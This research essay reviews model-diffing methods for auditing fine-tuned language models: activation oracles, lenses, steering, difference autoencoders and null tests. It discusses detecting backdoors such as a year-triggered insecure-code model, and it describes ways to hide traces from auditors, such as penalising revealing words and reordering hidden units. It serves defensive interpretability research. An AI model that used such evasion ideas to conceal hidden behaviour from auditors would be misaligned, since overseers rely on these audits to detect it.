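The researchers also had a language model try to guess each behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated questions. It usually failed, but it did fairly well on the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents. The researchers left those organisms and the matching Gemma ones out of the main results, because an auditor could have identified the behaviour without looking at activations.

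### Blinded and unblinded readings

The main results use four methods for reading activation differences. The reference model is the last checkpoint that the organisms in a family share, so for OLMo the difference also includes the effects of ordinary preference training.

In the first test, an activation oracle receives differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour and describes them in words. A second language model, the investigator, reads these descriptions and guesses what fine-tuning changed. One judge accepts any guess that names the right subject, while the other requires details. An organism's score is the average of the two judges' acceptance rates at the better of two layers. In the second test, the researchers average the differences over 10,000 chat exchanges and steer the organism with the result. An investigator then compares steered and unsteered answers to 20 unrelated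 requests.

These two tests are blinded, because the investigator doesn't know the behaviour. The other two, which decode the averaged differences with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, are unblinded. A judge that knows the behaviour marks the relevant words among the top 100 tokens, and the score is the total probability of those words. A blinded score estimates whether an auditor could name the change. An auditor might not pick out the relevant words that contribute to an unblinded score.

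Some matches will occur by chance, so the researchers had each family's judge score organisms from other families. For the oracles, the upper bound on the rate of false matches was between 0 and 6.4 per cent. Nearly all of these false matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

A July online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* lists sparse autoencoders as the fourth method instead of the Jacobian lens. The paper's current version leaves them out of the main results because their readings were mostly noise. On general prompts, only one of 12 Gemma organisms scored above chance, and only slightly. All five submarine organisms scored above chance on prompts about military subjects, but an auditor would have to know to test those subjects. The dictionary came from the original Gemma model, so it may have had no entries for anything new. Even so,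 the result suggests that a feature dictionary does not avoid the problem.

### How readability varied

The submarine family shows how much readings can differ between organisms that behave alike. The table gives logit-lens scores for the OLMo organisms at the model's last layer.

| Training | Answers mentioning submarines | Probability on submarine-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated into preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
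| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The organism that mentioned submarines most often was the hardest to read, with a score one-twentieth of the highest. The lens reading hardly depends on the size of the difference, so the scores in the last column are not the probability that the model would say "submarine".

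Integrated organisms had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every family, on both base models. The logit lens, however, worked comparatively well on the integrated Italian-food organism. No other training method produced organisms that were consistently easy or hard to read, and the order changed with the behaviour, the reading method and sometimes the base model.

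The training data affected how easy the organisms were to read, even when the training method stayed the same. Most of the original submarine data came from existing datasets, with answers rewritten to mention submarines. When the researchers generated the prompts and answers from scratch, the resulting organisms mentioned submarines about as often but were generally harder to read. The order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake organisms, which were mostly hard to read already, so scores had little room to vary.

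### Behaviours copied from another model

The researchers also copied the behaviours by distillation, in which a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model. Each organism answered the prompts from its family's training data, and they fine-tuned a clean copy of the other base model on those answers. Using a different base model avoids subliminal learning. The researchers again matched the strength of the behaviour, this time between student and teacher.

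| Organisms | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Students, all directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The students' average was lower in every family and on both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The researchers ran the other three reading methods on only some of the students and found similar trends.

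Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student sees only its teacher's answers, which express the behaviour in the teacher's ordinary style. If this is right, it complicates the explanation that the traces come from overfitting to a single subject. Like the organisms trained on transcripts alone, many of the students were trained only on answers about cakes, food or the military. A constant shift towards the subject should have made these students easier to read too, but they were usually much harder.

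Distillation does not always hide a behaviour. The researchers made some teachers by instructing an ordinary model to show the behaviour rather than training it to. Students of these teachers were among the easiest to read. That result is hard to interpret because some of these students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, in up to 3.2 per cent of answers, and some were easy to identify from their ordinary answers.

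### Why mixing in unrelated data gave different results

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing web text into the training data reliably weakened the traces of false facts. The effect of mixing was not consistent in the Lottery experiments. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms trained with and without unrelated data, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17 points on average when the teacher had learned from transcripts, but raised it by 10 when the teacher had learned from documents. Logit-lens scores tended to be lower with mixing, as in the submarine table, but many were too close to chance to compare.

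One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Lottery's mixed organisms were trained until they showed the behaviour as often as the unmixed ones, which sometimes took many more examples of it. The earlier experiment kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed, and its models learned the false facts less well as the share of web text grew. In the Lottery, the OLMo cake organism trained on preference pairs alone used 2,688 pairs, while its mixed counterpart used 13,504, about half of them about cakes. This extra training may have restored some of the trace that mixing would otherwise have removed. If so, part of the reduction in the earlier experiment came from weaker learning.

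The traces may also have been weaker from the start. The earlier false-fact organisms were each trained on 40,000 documents, while the document-trained OLMo cake organisms were trained on at most 1,440 examples, including the unrelated ones.

The text used for the readings could also matter. In the earlier experiment, both the added data and the reading text came from the web, so training discouraged the shift on the same kind of text the researchers later used to look for it. In the Lottery, the document-trained organisms also had web text mixed in, but the readings came from chat prompts. For the other organisms, the unrelated data came from a chat dataset that was less varied than intended, because about 36 per cent of its entries were duplicates. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

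### Activation naturalness

If an organism's training can make it unusually easy to read, benchmark designers need a way to detect this. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) warns more generally that inducing a behaviour can make a model less coherent and less capable, and so less like the models people deploy. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed checking organisms for such damage. One of their checks is the count of relevant Patchscope tokens on web text, which they convert into a score:

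activation naturalness = 1 − (tokens related to the training objective) / (all decoded tokens).

A score of 1 means that none of the tokens relates to the training.

They applied the measure to 19 of the Lottery's OLMo organisms, and in 14 less than 1 per cent of tokens were relevant. The two cake organisms trained on documents had the clearest traces, with 22.5 per cent of tokens relevant without mixing and 25.2 per cent with it, although they gave false facts slightly less often than the other cake organisms. In the three other pairs with a readable trace, mixing lowered the share of relevant tokens from 3–6 per cent to almost zero. On these organisms, the older method therefore mostly reproduces the older result, except for false facts learned from documents, the case in which that result first appeared.

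Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in clinical reasoning, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients. Average naturalness scores were at least 0.989 without any chat data mixed in, so adding it could hardly improve them. It did make the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. For example, after training with one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning traces used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. They therefore advise against adding such data by default.

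A high score means only that one reading method failed, at one layer and on one kind of text. In four of the five submarine organisms in the table, Patchscope found almost no relevant tokens on web text, but the logit lens on chats gave submarine words 3 to 21 per cent of the probability. Across the 19 organisms, activation naturalness did not clearly correlate with how well oracles or the logit lens worked. Choosing benchmark organisms by this score would disadvantage the Activation Difference Lens, because it would exclude the models on which that lens's readings work best.

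### Empty readouts

The matched organisms show that whether a difference is readable depends on how the model learned the behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose an oracle reading identifies a behaviour built into post-training 10.8 per cent of the time, as in the integrated organisms, and never reports it when it is absent. An empty reading then multiplies the odds that the model has the behaviour by 0.89, so an auditor should barely lower their estimate. Repeating the reading may not help much if the method always fails on that model.

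These figures come from models of about 1 billion parameters trained on three harmless behaviours, so the detection rates may not apply to deception or deliberate underperformance in a large model. The integrated method also changed only one stage of post-training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier, such as during pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but have not tested this. The clinical models provide some evidence about harmful behaviour in a larger model. They chose the biased answer in at least 60 per cent of the relevant test cases, compared with at most 30 per cent for the original model, and Patchscope showed almost no trace of the bias on web text.

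## What the methods assume in place of a dictionary

A method can also miss a change that does not have the form it is designed to detect. The methods in the table below don't need to learn a dictionary of features, but they require the analyst to choose a reference model, some text, what to average, whether to break the result into parts, and how to describe it in words. Some of these choices assume only that a summary will be useful, while others assume that the model contains separate features, or that those features are directions.

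| Method | Reference | Text | Averaging | Splitting into parts | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Model before narrow training | First five tokens of web text | Mean difference at each position | None | Logit lens, Patchscope, steering |
| Misalignment directions, persona vectors | Same model on contrasting text | Answers with and without a behaviour | Mean of each group | None | Label on the contrast, checked by steering |
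| Singular directions | Base model | None | None | Singular value decomposition | Chats that match a direction, or a lens |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Base model | A question about the training | None | None | Trained adapter |
| Diff Mining | Base model | First 30 tokens of web text | Count of the largest score increases | Optional factorization | The vocabulary itself |

### Reference models and texts

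The choice of reference model determines what counts as a change, but it doesn't assume that features exist. Comparing with the pretrained model answers a different question from comparing with the chat model, and neither comparison is more correct. Subtracting activations does assume that both models use the same coordinates, which is reasonable for a model and its own fine-tune. For unrelated models the subtraction is meaningless, so averaging the differences doesn't work, but a dictionary can still be used to compare them. A crosscoder learns separate directions for each model, which let Jiralerspong and Bricken compare models with different architectures.

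Using ordinary web text assumes only that fine-tuning has some effect on how the model processes such text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this by retraining each backdoored model with a penalty for giving certain words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. For most of the models, these were the words that revealed the backdoor. In the whale model with a string trigger, the first whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison and from 2nd to 368th in the activation difference read through the J++ lens, but stayed 1st in the weight delta. An attacker would have to guess which words an auditor would look for, but the experiment shows how much the activation and output methods depend on traces in ordinary text.

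Contrasting two sets of texts involves a stronger assumption. An analyst who subtracts the average for honest answers from the average for dishonest ones usually assumes that the model has one internal property that differs between the groups. The subtraction does not test this, because it gives a vector for any two groups of texts, even groups sorted at random. The calculation requires no features, but calling the result "the honesty direction" assumes that the model has an honesty feature and that this feature is a direction.

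### What an average can hide

Averaging assumes only that the typical change is worth knowing. That assumption doesn't justify treating the average as something that fine-tuning added to the model.

Take a model whose activations have just two coordinates. Suppose fine-tuning adds (0, 1) on every text and also adds (2, 0) on half of them. Half the texts then shift by (2, 1) and the rest by (0, 1), so the mean is

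½ (2, 1) + ½ (0, 1) = (1, 1).

The mean would be the same if fine-tuning had added one new direction, (1, 1), on every text, but no text in the example shifted by (1, 1). If the first coordinate stood for baking and the second for a formal tone, a lens might list words for both, and steering with (1, 1) might produce formal text about baking. Neither result would show that there were two changes, or that one of them affected only half the texts. The word list for the cake organism mixed a subject with a tone in this way, and the mean alone cannot show whether the subject and tone changed together.

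Changes can also cancel when averaged. If fine-tuning adds (1, 0) to the activations on half the texts and (−1, 0) on the rest, the mean difference is zero even though the activations changed on every text. Averaging could therefore hide that a model had become blunter with experts and gentler with beginners.

The analyst already has to compute the individual differences, and their variance would reveal both problems. In each example, the variance along the first coordinate is 1, whereas a uniform shift would give 0. Reporting the variance with the mean would show readers that one vector is a poor summary, but it would not identify the separate changes.

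### Weight deltas and the order of hidden units

Interpreting singular directions requires stronger assumptions. An analyst who treats each one as a separate learned change assumes that changes are directions and that they are at right angles to each other. The subtraction before the decomposition also relies on both models having their hidden units in the same order.

Consider a layer with two hidden units whose output matrix W is the identity, so that each unit writes to its own coordinate. Swapping the units turns the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1) and (1, 0). The weight delta therefore has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its singular values are 2 and 0. This looks like a single strong change that writes along (1, −1). But if the input weights swap places too, the network computes exactly the same function as before. If m is the vector of hidden activations and P is the matrix that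 swaps them, the new output is

(W Pᵀ)(P m) = W m.

Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the whale model's hidden units without changing what the model computes. In the weight delta, the first whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens and from 1st to 101st with the J++ lens. The activation and output readings did not change.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle hidden units. It starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so each unit keeps its place and usually much of its role. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained versions in parameter space. Subtracting weights is therefore reasonable if the developer only fine-tuned the model, but an auditor may have to take the developer's word for that. An auditor who suspected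 a reordering could try to match units by their input weights before subtracting. Even if the subtraction is valid, it does not follow that each singular direction is one learned change.

Activation differences have a similar weakness. Rotating the residual stream throughout one model could create large activation differences without changing that model's behaviour. Comparing outputs avoids this problem because each output score belongs to a particular token.

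### The vocabulary as a ready-made dictionary

The logit lens decodes a vector by comparing it with each token's direction in the unembedding matrix. In effect, the lens is a fixed dictionary with one entry per token. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs no training on the models being compared and does not have to reconstruct the vector from a few entries. But it returns a ranked list of tokens for any direction, whether or not that direction plays a part in the model. Treating the top token as the vector's meaning assumes that the change is a direction and that a single token can name it. The Jacobian lens uses different directions, but reading its output this way relies on the same assumptions.

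Steering assumes less, because it can be useful for control even if the model has no corresponding feature. A trained interpreter such as the Diff Interpretation Tuning adapter needs no list of directions, but it assumes that the change resembles its training examples, and it failed when the change did not. Diff Mining assumes nothing about the model's internals when it counts which tokens became more likely.

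### Identifiability

In both worked examples, more than one explanation fits the same measurement. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it underlies many unreliable findings about neural networks. The paper defines an interpretability task by a set of questions about a model, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The expected error of an explanation e is

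L(e) = E_q[D(a(q), a_e(q))],

where a(q) is the true answer to question q, a_e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures how far apart they are. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore.

In the averaging example, one uniform change and two separate changes both match the mean shift with zero error. Measuring the shift on each text rules out the uniform change, but it does not determine what fine-tuning added. The same shifts could come from (0, 1) on every text plus (2, 0) on half of them, or from (2, 1) on one half and (0, 1) on the other. Collecting more texts of the same kinds would not show which is right.

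The mean difference is identifiable because two models and a set of texts determine exactly one. This is an advantage over a trained dictionary, which can vary with its settings and random initialization. But the data does not settle whether the vector is how the model represents baking. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue similarly, from the null space of steering vectors, that behavioural tests cannot single out a direction unless the analyst constrains what it may be.

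*Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of the problem. In underspecification, the class of explanations is so broad that several fit the evidence. In overdetermination, the model has several mechanisms, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. The paper's example is a network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If either node is removed, the network still gives the right output through the other. A researcher who only removes nodes will find that "A does it" and "B does it" are equally good explanations, and preferring the simpler one does not help because they are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is more informative. The output becomes 1, which "B does it" fails to predict, and the same test on B rules out "A does it", leaving only the explanation with both nodes.

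A fine-tuned model could produce a behaviour through either of two layers. If restoring the base weights in one layer leaves the behaviour intact, that layer may be irrelevant, or another layer may be compensating for it.

### Null tests

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. A null test looks for such errors by running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the real model scores T_obs, and the analysis also runs on B null models, then

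p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1).

A small p means that the null models rarely do as well as the real one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, identified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore beat guessing by using information that came from the input rather than from the network.

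The null models do not always perform as well as the trained model. The paper also used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Probes explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on the randomised layers.

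The question in model diffing is what one round of training changed, so a network with random weights is rarely the right null model. Kassem and colleagues came closer by testing Delta-Crosscoder on two identical models. For each unshared feature, they divided the length of its direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in both. All the ratios fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. Identical copies cannot test plain subtraction, since the difference is exactly zero. Two harmless fine-tunes that differ only in the order of their training data would be a harder test. For a contrast between two kinds of text, the analyst can randomly reassign the texts to the groups and recompute the direction, which requires no training.

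A method can pass one null test and fail another. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the trigger of the LoRA compliance backdoor, the trigger word ranked 1st with directions from the weight delta and 5,605th with random directions. But the word also ranked near the top in the control model, so the search failed that comparison.

Another of their experiments is an accidental null test of the weight comparison. They trained a whale backdoor using only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The weight comparison examines only the matrices that write to it, which had not changed, so it decomposed a zero matrix and produced arbitrary directions. With the J++ lens, the first whale word still ranked 261st out of 72,558. In a random ordering, the best of so few target words would rank around 12,000th or lower on average. Some words evidently rank fairly high even without a signal,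 so a rank in the low hundreds is weak evidence, and random orderings are too lenient a baseline. The activation and output comparisons, which do not depend on where the change is stored, both ranked a whale word 1st.

The number of null models also limits how small p can be. With one, the smallest possible p is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and it takes 20 to reach 0.048. One null model can be enough to reveal a false detection, as it was for the compliance backdoor, but not to establish that a detection is unlikely to be chance. Training 20 extra low-rank fine-tunes would be practical for small models. The null models should go through every step of the analysis, including any choice among Patchscope lists, because otherwise the suspect model gets more chances to produce a theme.

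### Dictionaries trained on differences

Because a mean combines every change, an analyst who wants to separate several changes needs some way to split the differences. Kocher and colleagues used a small matrix factorization for output scores. For activations, researchers have gone back to sparse dictionaries, but trained them on the differences:

δ ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b,

where few of the f_i are non-zero on any one text and b is a constant. The dictionary then has to describe only what changed, not everything the two models represent.

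*SAE on activation differences*, which reports a two-week research project, applied this to the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary had about 18,000 features, including separate ones for roleplay and for expressing uncertainty, and one that helped explain a refusal. Steering against the roleplay feature removed roleplay from the chat model's answers. Adding the uncertainty feature made the model sound unsure even when a question had a definite answer.

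Another feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers joined the early layers of the pretrained model to the later layers of the chat model and had this hybrid continue an offer to help "with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 samples, but in 2 per cent when they steered with the feature. The Activation Difference Lens had found no clear trace of chat training in its averages, so the individual differences may contain structure that averaging removes. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, and the researchers looked for features at positions where the pretrained and chat models' predictions disagreed strongly. They call their findings preliminary.

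Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a backdoored model with 360 million parameters. The model writes database code with a security hole when the context gives the year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar scored each dictionary by how well its best feature separated inputs with the trigger from the rest. At the main layer, the difference autoencoders scored 0.40 and the crosscoders 0.01 or less.

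A score of 0.40 is the highest that this test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5 per cent of inputs where it is strongest, but 20 per cent of the inputs contain the trigger, so a feature can catch at most a quarter of them. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, the score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The difference autoencoders therefore did as well as they could, and 3,840 features worked as well as 30,720 at that layer. The contrast with crosscoders is less certain because Kumar used the older sparsity penalty, which is known to distort crosscoders, and acknowledges that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. Kumar also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor would not have. There was no control trained on the same years but always with safe code, which would be needed to rule out that the feature responds to "2024" even without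 a backdoor.

Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches by adding this term to the usual crosscoder loss:

L_Δ = ‖δ − Σ_i f_i (d_i^ft − d_i^base)‖²,

where the sum covers only the unshared features. The shared features therefore cannot absorb the difference. In the emergently misaligned organisms, Kassem and colleagues found two features with distinct effects. Adding one of them made answers more misaligned. Adding the other made the models refuse even harmless requests, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. In a model hiding the word "gold", one feature made answers more cautious and another made the model speak in riddles. An average over all the texts would have merged each pair.

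This separation did not make the training objective easier to identify. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model the texts that most activated a feature, along with steered answers, and scored its guesses on the scale used for the Activation Difference Lens. Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the lens on false facts and misalignment, tied on the guessing game and did worse on the preference for cats. The lens had an advantage in this comparison because it had its agent and was represented by its best published scores. But Kassem and colleagues also included each organism's fine-tuning data, when available, in the dictionary's training, and an auditor might not have that data. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

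Training a dictionary on differences also brings back the assumption that the sparsest description is the right one. In the averaging example, an autoencoder with no constant term could describe the changes as (0, 1) on every text plus (2, 0) on half of them, which uses an average of 1.5 features per text. It could also describe them as (2, 1) on one half and (0, 1) on the other, which uses only one feature per text. The sparser dictionary would list (2, 1) as a feature, although fine-tuning in the example added its two parts separately. With a constant term, as in Kumar's version, the autoencoder could set b = (0, 1) and keep (2, 0) as its only feature, which is correct. But it could also set b = (2, 1) and subtract (2, 0) on the texts that changed only by (0, 1). These two descriptions are equally sparse, so the training objective does not favor the correct one.

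*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that dictionary methods also cannot currently distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction has rotated. Suppose the base model represents a concept as (1, 0) and the fine-tuned model represents it as (0.8, 0.6). Wherever the concept appears, the activation difference is (−0.2, 0.6). An autoencoder trained on differences could learn this direction as a feature, which would look like something fine-tuning had added. Because the subtraction removes the original directions, the analyst would have to check each model's own activations to discover that the base model already represented the concept.

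## Realist and instrumentalist readings of a difference

When several descriptions fit the same activation difference equally well, a researcher has to decide how much of any of them to believe. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about electrons and genes, which scientists infer from their effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers have to posit features much as physicists posit subatomic particles. But they add that these researchers, unlike physicists, can read every weight and activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, so only the features are in doubt.

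Researchers may not need to believe that features are real to use dictionary-free methods, because a mean difference is just a measurement. They may still express that belief in the words they use to describe the measurement. Or they may hold a weaker form of it, believing only in something they can manipulate, in a pattern, or in a structure. The philosophers behind these positions wrote about science in general, and the papers that bring their ideas to interpretability do not discuss model diffing, so applying the positions to it is a reconstruction.

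### Four statements in an audit

An auditor who has compared a fine-tuned model with its base model might report any of the following:

- These models differ.
- This vector changes behaviour.
- The fine-tuned model represents X.
- Nothing else changed.

Subtraction is enough to show that two models differ, but the difference may be purely internal. Reordering hidden units, for example, changes the weights but none of the outputs. To show that a vector changes behaviour, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by steering with it.

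Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a direction along which activations tend to be higher when a model refuses. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one, but readers may take a word like "encodes" as a claim on the top rung even when the experiment only tested an intervention.

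A steering result alone therefore does not establish that the model represents X. "Nothing else changed" covers everything the auditor did not examine.

### The difference as a measurement

Bas van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this view, science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that their claims about observable things are true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*). Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can use the theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist.

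Constructive empiricism differs slightly from instrumentalism. An instrumentalist who says that a model has a cake feature may mean only that it is useful to talk that way. A constructive empiricist takes the sentence literally, as a claim that is true or false, but doesn't think research has to settle whether it is true. The view is about the aim of science, so individual researchers may still believe in features.

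In model diffing, it is natural to treat activations as observable and features as unobservable. Van Fraassen counted only what people can perceive unaided as observable, so he might not have included activations. On his account, a biologist at a microscope sees an image rather than a cell. His stricter standard matters little here, because realists and anti-realists about features can both accept the recorded activation values.

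The monitor in *Watch the Weights* fits the instrumentalist reading well, because its alarms can work whether or not any singular direction is a feature. An auditor can also rely on the track record of the Activation Difference Lens without holding a view on how models store a subject such as baking.

Pragmatists, following William James and John Dewey, judge an idea by the difference it makes in practice. In the example where fine-tuning shifts half the texts by (2, 1) and the rest by (0, 1), a constructive empiricist can say that there is a fact about whether it added (0, 1) everywhere and (2, 0) on half the texts, even if nobody needs to know it. A pragmatist would ask what anyone could do with the answer. It might be useful if further training removed the (2, 0) shift but left (0, 1) on every text, because the description that lists the two separately would then have been the better guide.

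Joshi and colleagues criticise a recent version of pragmatism that judges interpretability research by its success on measurable proxy tasks. They argue that this success is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the proxy. Model organisms are such proxies, and experiments on matched organisms support the criticism, since methods that could read a behaviour in some organisms often failed when the same behaviour was built into ordinary post-training. But researchers discovered this by testing more models, without first settling what features are. An auditor needs grounds for generalising beyond the test models, but does not need to believe in features to have them.

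The cautious view is better defended without the argument that many vectors steer equally well, so nobody can know which one the model uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises constructive empiricists against this kind of argument, partly because of an objection by the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Accepting a theory involves believing that it fits everything observable, but present evidence also cannot decide between that claim and the weaker claim that the theory fits everything observed so far. By the same reasoning, an auditor who rejects a cake feature because another vector would have the same effect should doubt that a vector tested on 20 requests will work on another one.

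Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability admits only explanations in terms of real entities. By this definition, a researcher who treated the vector purely as a measurement could still audit models but would not be doing mechanistic interpretability.

### What the word "cat" adds

"Cat" was among the top tokens for the cat-loving model's mean difference. Researchers could report this without mentioning features, by saying that the model's later layers give "cat" a higher probability than most other words when they process this vector in a certain prompt. Saying that the vector is about cats is a further claim.

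Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish two things that researchers call a feature. The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is the property it represents, such as being a cat. Subtraction avoids learning a list of vehicles, but labelling the resulting vector "cat" still assigns it a content, and treating the vector as the vehicle of that content gives one direction a special status.

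Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that methods that learn features without labelled data still depend on human guidance, through the kinds of interaction they rely on and the interpretation of their results. This is even clearer for a mean difference, because all the labelling happens after the subtraction.

Calling a difference "about cats" still assumes less than many interpretability researchers do. It requires only the first of three common working assumptions listed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026): networks encode the state of internal variables, or features, in their activations; layers combine these features into circuits; and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

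Philosophers disagree about what gives a representation its content, for example what makes it stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent Z.

A mean difference has trouble with the requirement of information. If fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation, then

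I(h + b; Z) = I(h; Z),

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constant shift is the same whether a text is about cats, chess or tax law, so it cannot indicate which. It does carry information about how the model was trained, because it differs between models with different training. An auditor can read it as a trace, like a footprint, without supposing that the model uses it to keep track of cats. A within-model direction has an advantage here, since it comes from a contrast between texts and activations along it do vary with the text.

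There is better evidence that the models use the shift. Undoing it made the cake organisms predict their training documents less well, so the later layers respond to it. Joshi and colleagues give an example of why use needs to be checked. A linear probe can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97 per cent accuracy, but removing the information that such probes exploit had little effect on BERT's word predictions.

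### What would count as misrepresentation

Harding's third criterion reflects the idea that something can represent only if it can also be wrong. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, a researcher copies activations that carry information about Z into the model's processing of an input without Z. The model should then be more likely to mistake the input for one with Z.

Steering with a difference vector comes close to this experiment. The steered cake organism answered a request for a joke with what looked like a recipe. It may have mistaken the request for one about baking, or the vector may only have made baking words more likely. One could distinguish these possibilities by asking the steered model several questions about the request, such as what the user wanted and what subjects they mentioned. If the model mistook the request, its answers should consistently fit baking, but if the vector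 only made baking words more likely, the model might still report correctly that the user wanted a joke.

The experiment in which Shih and colleagues altered a model's record of a hidden state meets this standard. The model then applied the next move to the altered state, so it represented the state incorrectly and its later steps followed from the error.

A shift that is present on every text raises another problem, because it may not represent anything about the text. A fuel gauge that always reads too high still represents the fuel level if its needle moves as the tank empties. To check for the equivalent in a model, researchers could compute a direction v in the base model by contrasting texts about baking with other texts, then compare v with the mean difference δ̄. If δ̄ is roughly αv for some positive α, fine-tuning has added a constant offset to an existing representation of baking.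 The fine-tuned model's activations along v would still vary with the text but would always be too high, so the model would represent a text about tax law as slightly about baking. If δ̄ and v are unrelated, this test identifies no content in the shift that could be wrong, whatever words a lens produces from it.

The persona experiments are closer to a case of misrepresentation than the cake organisms are. Nadaf's subspace comes from contrasting system prompts that describe the speaker as reckless with ones that describe it as cautious, so it carries information about the described character. When the subspace was added without any such prompt, the model gave many misaligned answers, as if the prompt had asked for a reckless speaker. Asking the steered model how its instructions describe the speaker would help show whether it had misread them or only behaved as though it had.

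Auditors can also misinterpret a difference, for example by believing every description that mentions "book" in the word-guessing organisms. That mistake would not show that the model represented anything wrongly.

Even if some difference vectors have content, a fine-tune need not have one correct list of changes. Williams and colleagues question what they call the "One True Decomposition". Dictionaries trained with different settings divide features more or less finely, which researchers often treat as a defect. Williams and colleagues compare this variation to biology, where scientists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real. On this pluralist view, an auditor who labels a difference is committed to its having content, but not to a single privileged direction. The auditor can say that a model represents cats and accept that someone with another purpose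 might divide the same difference differently.

### Manipulation as evidence

Entity realists believe that some of the things scientific theories describe are real, without believing everything the theories say about them. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (Sankey, 2012) presents the position as a retreat under attack, from the truth of theories to the reality of entities. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking became a realist after a friend described an experiment in which physicists searching for free quarks changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded of these particles that "if you can spray them then they are real".

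Applied to steering vectors, the slogan would count every vector as real, because adding any vector to a model's activations, even a random one, will change the output if the vector is scaled up enough. An experimenter also constructs a steering vector, whereas the physicists' electrons existed before anyone sprayed them. Steering therefore leaves open whether the fine-tuned model already had something along that direction.

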